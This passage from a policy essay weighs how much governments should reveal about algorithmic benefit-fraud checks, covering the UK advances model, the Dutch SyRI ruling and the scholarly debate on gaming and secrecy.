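The department has published a general description of the advances model, but not the signals it uses. In December 2024, The Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the department had released under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department withheld details of the groups affected, partly because it thought those details could help people game the system.

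Ordinary claimants can't change their age or nationality to avoid a check, so this argument is weak for them. It is stronger for identity thieves, who can choose whose details to steal. But the department could publish much of what the public needs without revealing any signals. Suppose the model refers 120 of every 1,000 requests from one group and 60 of every 1,000 from another, and finds 20 false requests in each. It has delayed 100 honest people in the first group and 40 in the second. These figures show that the burden is uneven, but a fraudster learns almost nothing from them about what triggers a referral.

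In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She listed other measures against fraud and error, including up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, but gave none of the figures he had asked for.

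The reply depends on the word "directly". The advances model sends requests to an employee, whose check may lead to an investigation. For a claimant waiting for money, the distinction matters less than how often the model is wrong, which the reply left out.

The Netherlands used a system called SyRI, which combined government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators because people could adjust their behaviour. In 2020, a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court didn't order the government to publish the indicators. A government could therefore try to satisfy such a court while keeping its indicators secret by letting independent experts inspect them.

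### The argument for secrecy

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky argue that disclosure laws affect both the people who game an algorithm and the decision-makers who change it in response, with mixed results for accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom.

Disclosure rules meant to help claimants can hurt honest ones. If disclosure leads to more false claims, an agency may demand more documents or raise its cut-off, as in the theory of strategic classification. It may also rely more on traits that people can't change, such as age. That would make the system harder to game but more likely to discriminate.

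Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg reply in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that officials and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. They propose asking how closely the data match what the decision is supposed to depend on, how easily people can change the data, and whether such changes would lead to wrong decisions. By this test, a government can more safely disclose how it uses a salary reported by an employer than how it counts the appliances in a home. Sometimes people change their data without causing a wrong decision, as when a sick claimant learns that she needs a doctor's letter and gets a truthful one.

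Cofone and Strandburg conclude that useful disclosure is often possible. The experiment in Kenya partly supports this, since a rule designed to resist gaming lost much less accuracy when the app revealed it. But AI tools have since made photographs, letters and invoices easier to fake, which strengthens the case for hiding how an agency checks documents, though not for hiding the rules on who qualifies.

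Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when people can apply repeatedly. Suppose an agency hides a whole-number cut-off between 0 and 100 and answers only yes or no. Someone who can submit any score could start at 50, halve the remaining range each time, and find the cut-off in at most seven attempts. A real system has many inputs, so this would take longer, but an organised gang with many stolen identities can make the extra attempts. A family that applies once learns only that it failed. Limiting repeated applications and linking those that share a bank account or phone number would hinder the gang without hiding the rule from the family.

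### Four kinds of disclosure

A government could disclose the legal criteria, the code, the fraud signals or the reasons for one decision, and each disclosure has different effects. People who argue about transparency often treat all of these as a single decision rule that the government must either publish or hide.

| What the agency discloses | Value to an honest claimant | Value to a cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
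| Legal criteria | High: she knows whether to apply and what to prove | Some: he knows which facts to fake |
| Source code | Indirect: experts can find errors that affect her | Varies: he may find exact weights and bugs |
| Fraud signals | Low: she has little use for them before a dispute | High: he knows what to avoid |
| Reasons in one case | High: she can correct a mistake | Some: he learns why one attempt failed |

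An agency should always publish the legal criteria. An eligible person who doesn't know the income limit for a poverty benefit may never apply, and a cheat can usually guess that the benefit depends on income anyway. Secret criteria would also prevent courts from checking whether officials had followed the law.

The case for publishing code depends on what the code contains. Bosco's code was supposed to translate public rules into software, so releasing it should reveal mistakes rather than secrets. A poverty score's code also contains the weights, so a confidential inspection like the one the Tribunal Supremo described is safer for a poverty score. The inspectors must be free to publish the errors they find, or the people affected may never learn of them.

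Secrecy is most justified for fraud signals. If an insurer announces that it checks every invoice above £1,000, it will receive many for £990. An honest claimant gains little from knowing the threshold, and she might even alter a truthful claim to avoid suspicion. But secrecy also makes it easier to hide a biased or useless signal, so an independent body should test the signals regularly and publish how often they delay honest people in different groups. If some checks are random, a fraudster who learns the signals still can't be sure of escaping detection.

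Telling claimants the reasons in their own case matters most when the agency refuses a claim or accuses someone of fraud. Michigan's questionnaires failed partly because they didn't tell people what their employers had reported. An agency could instead name the disputed fact, such as a company number on an invoice that doesn't appear in the official register. A claimant who got the invoice from a dishonest garage could then show that she paid for real repairs. A forger would learn to use a genuine number, but the agency could ask that company whether it had issued the invoice.

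A flag that only leads to a quick check needs less explanation. If every referral came with full reasons, fraudsters could submit small claims to learn what triggers a flag. The agency can instead tell the claimant that it is reviewing her claim, what evidence it needs and when it will decide. But if the review drags on, the delay can do as much harm as a refusal to someone who needs the money for food. She then needs to know which fact is holding up her claim so that she can respond to it.
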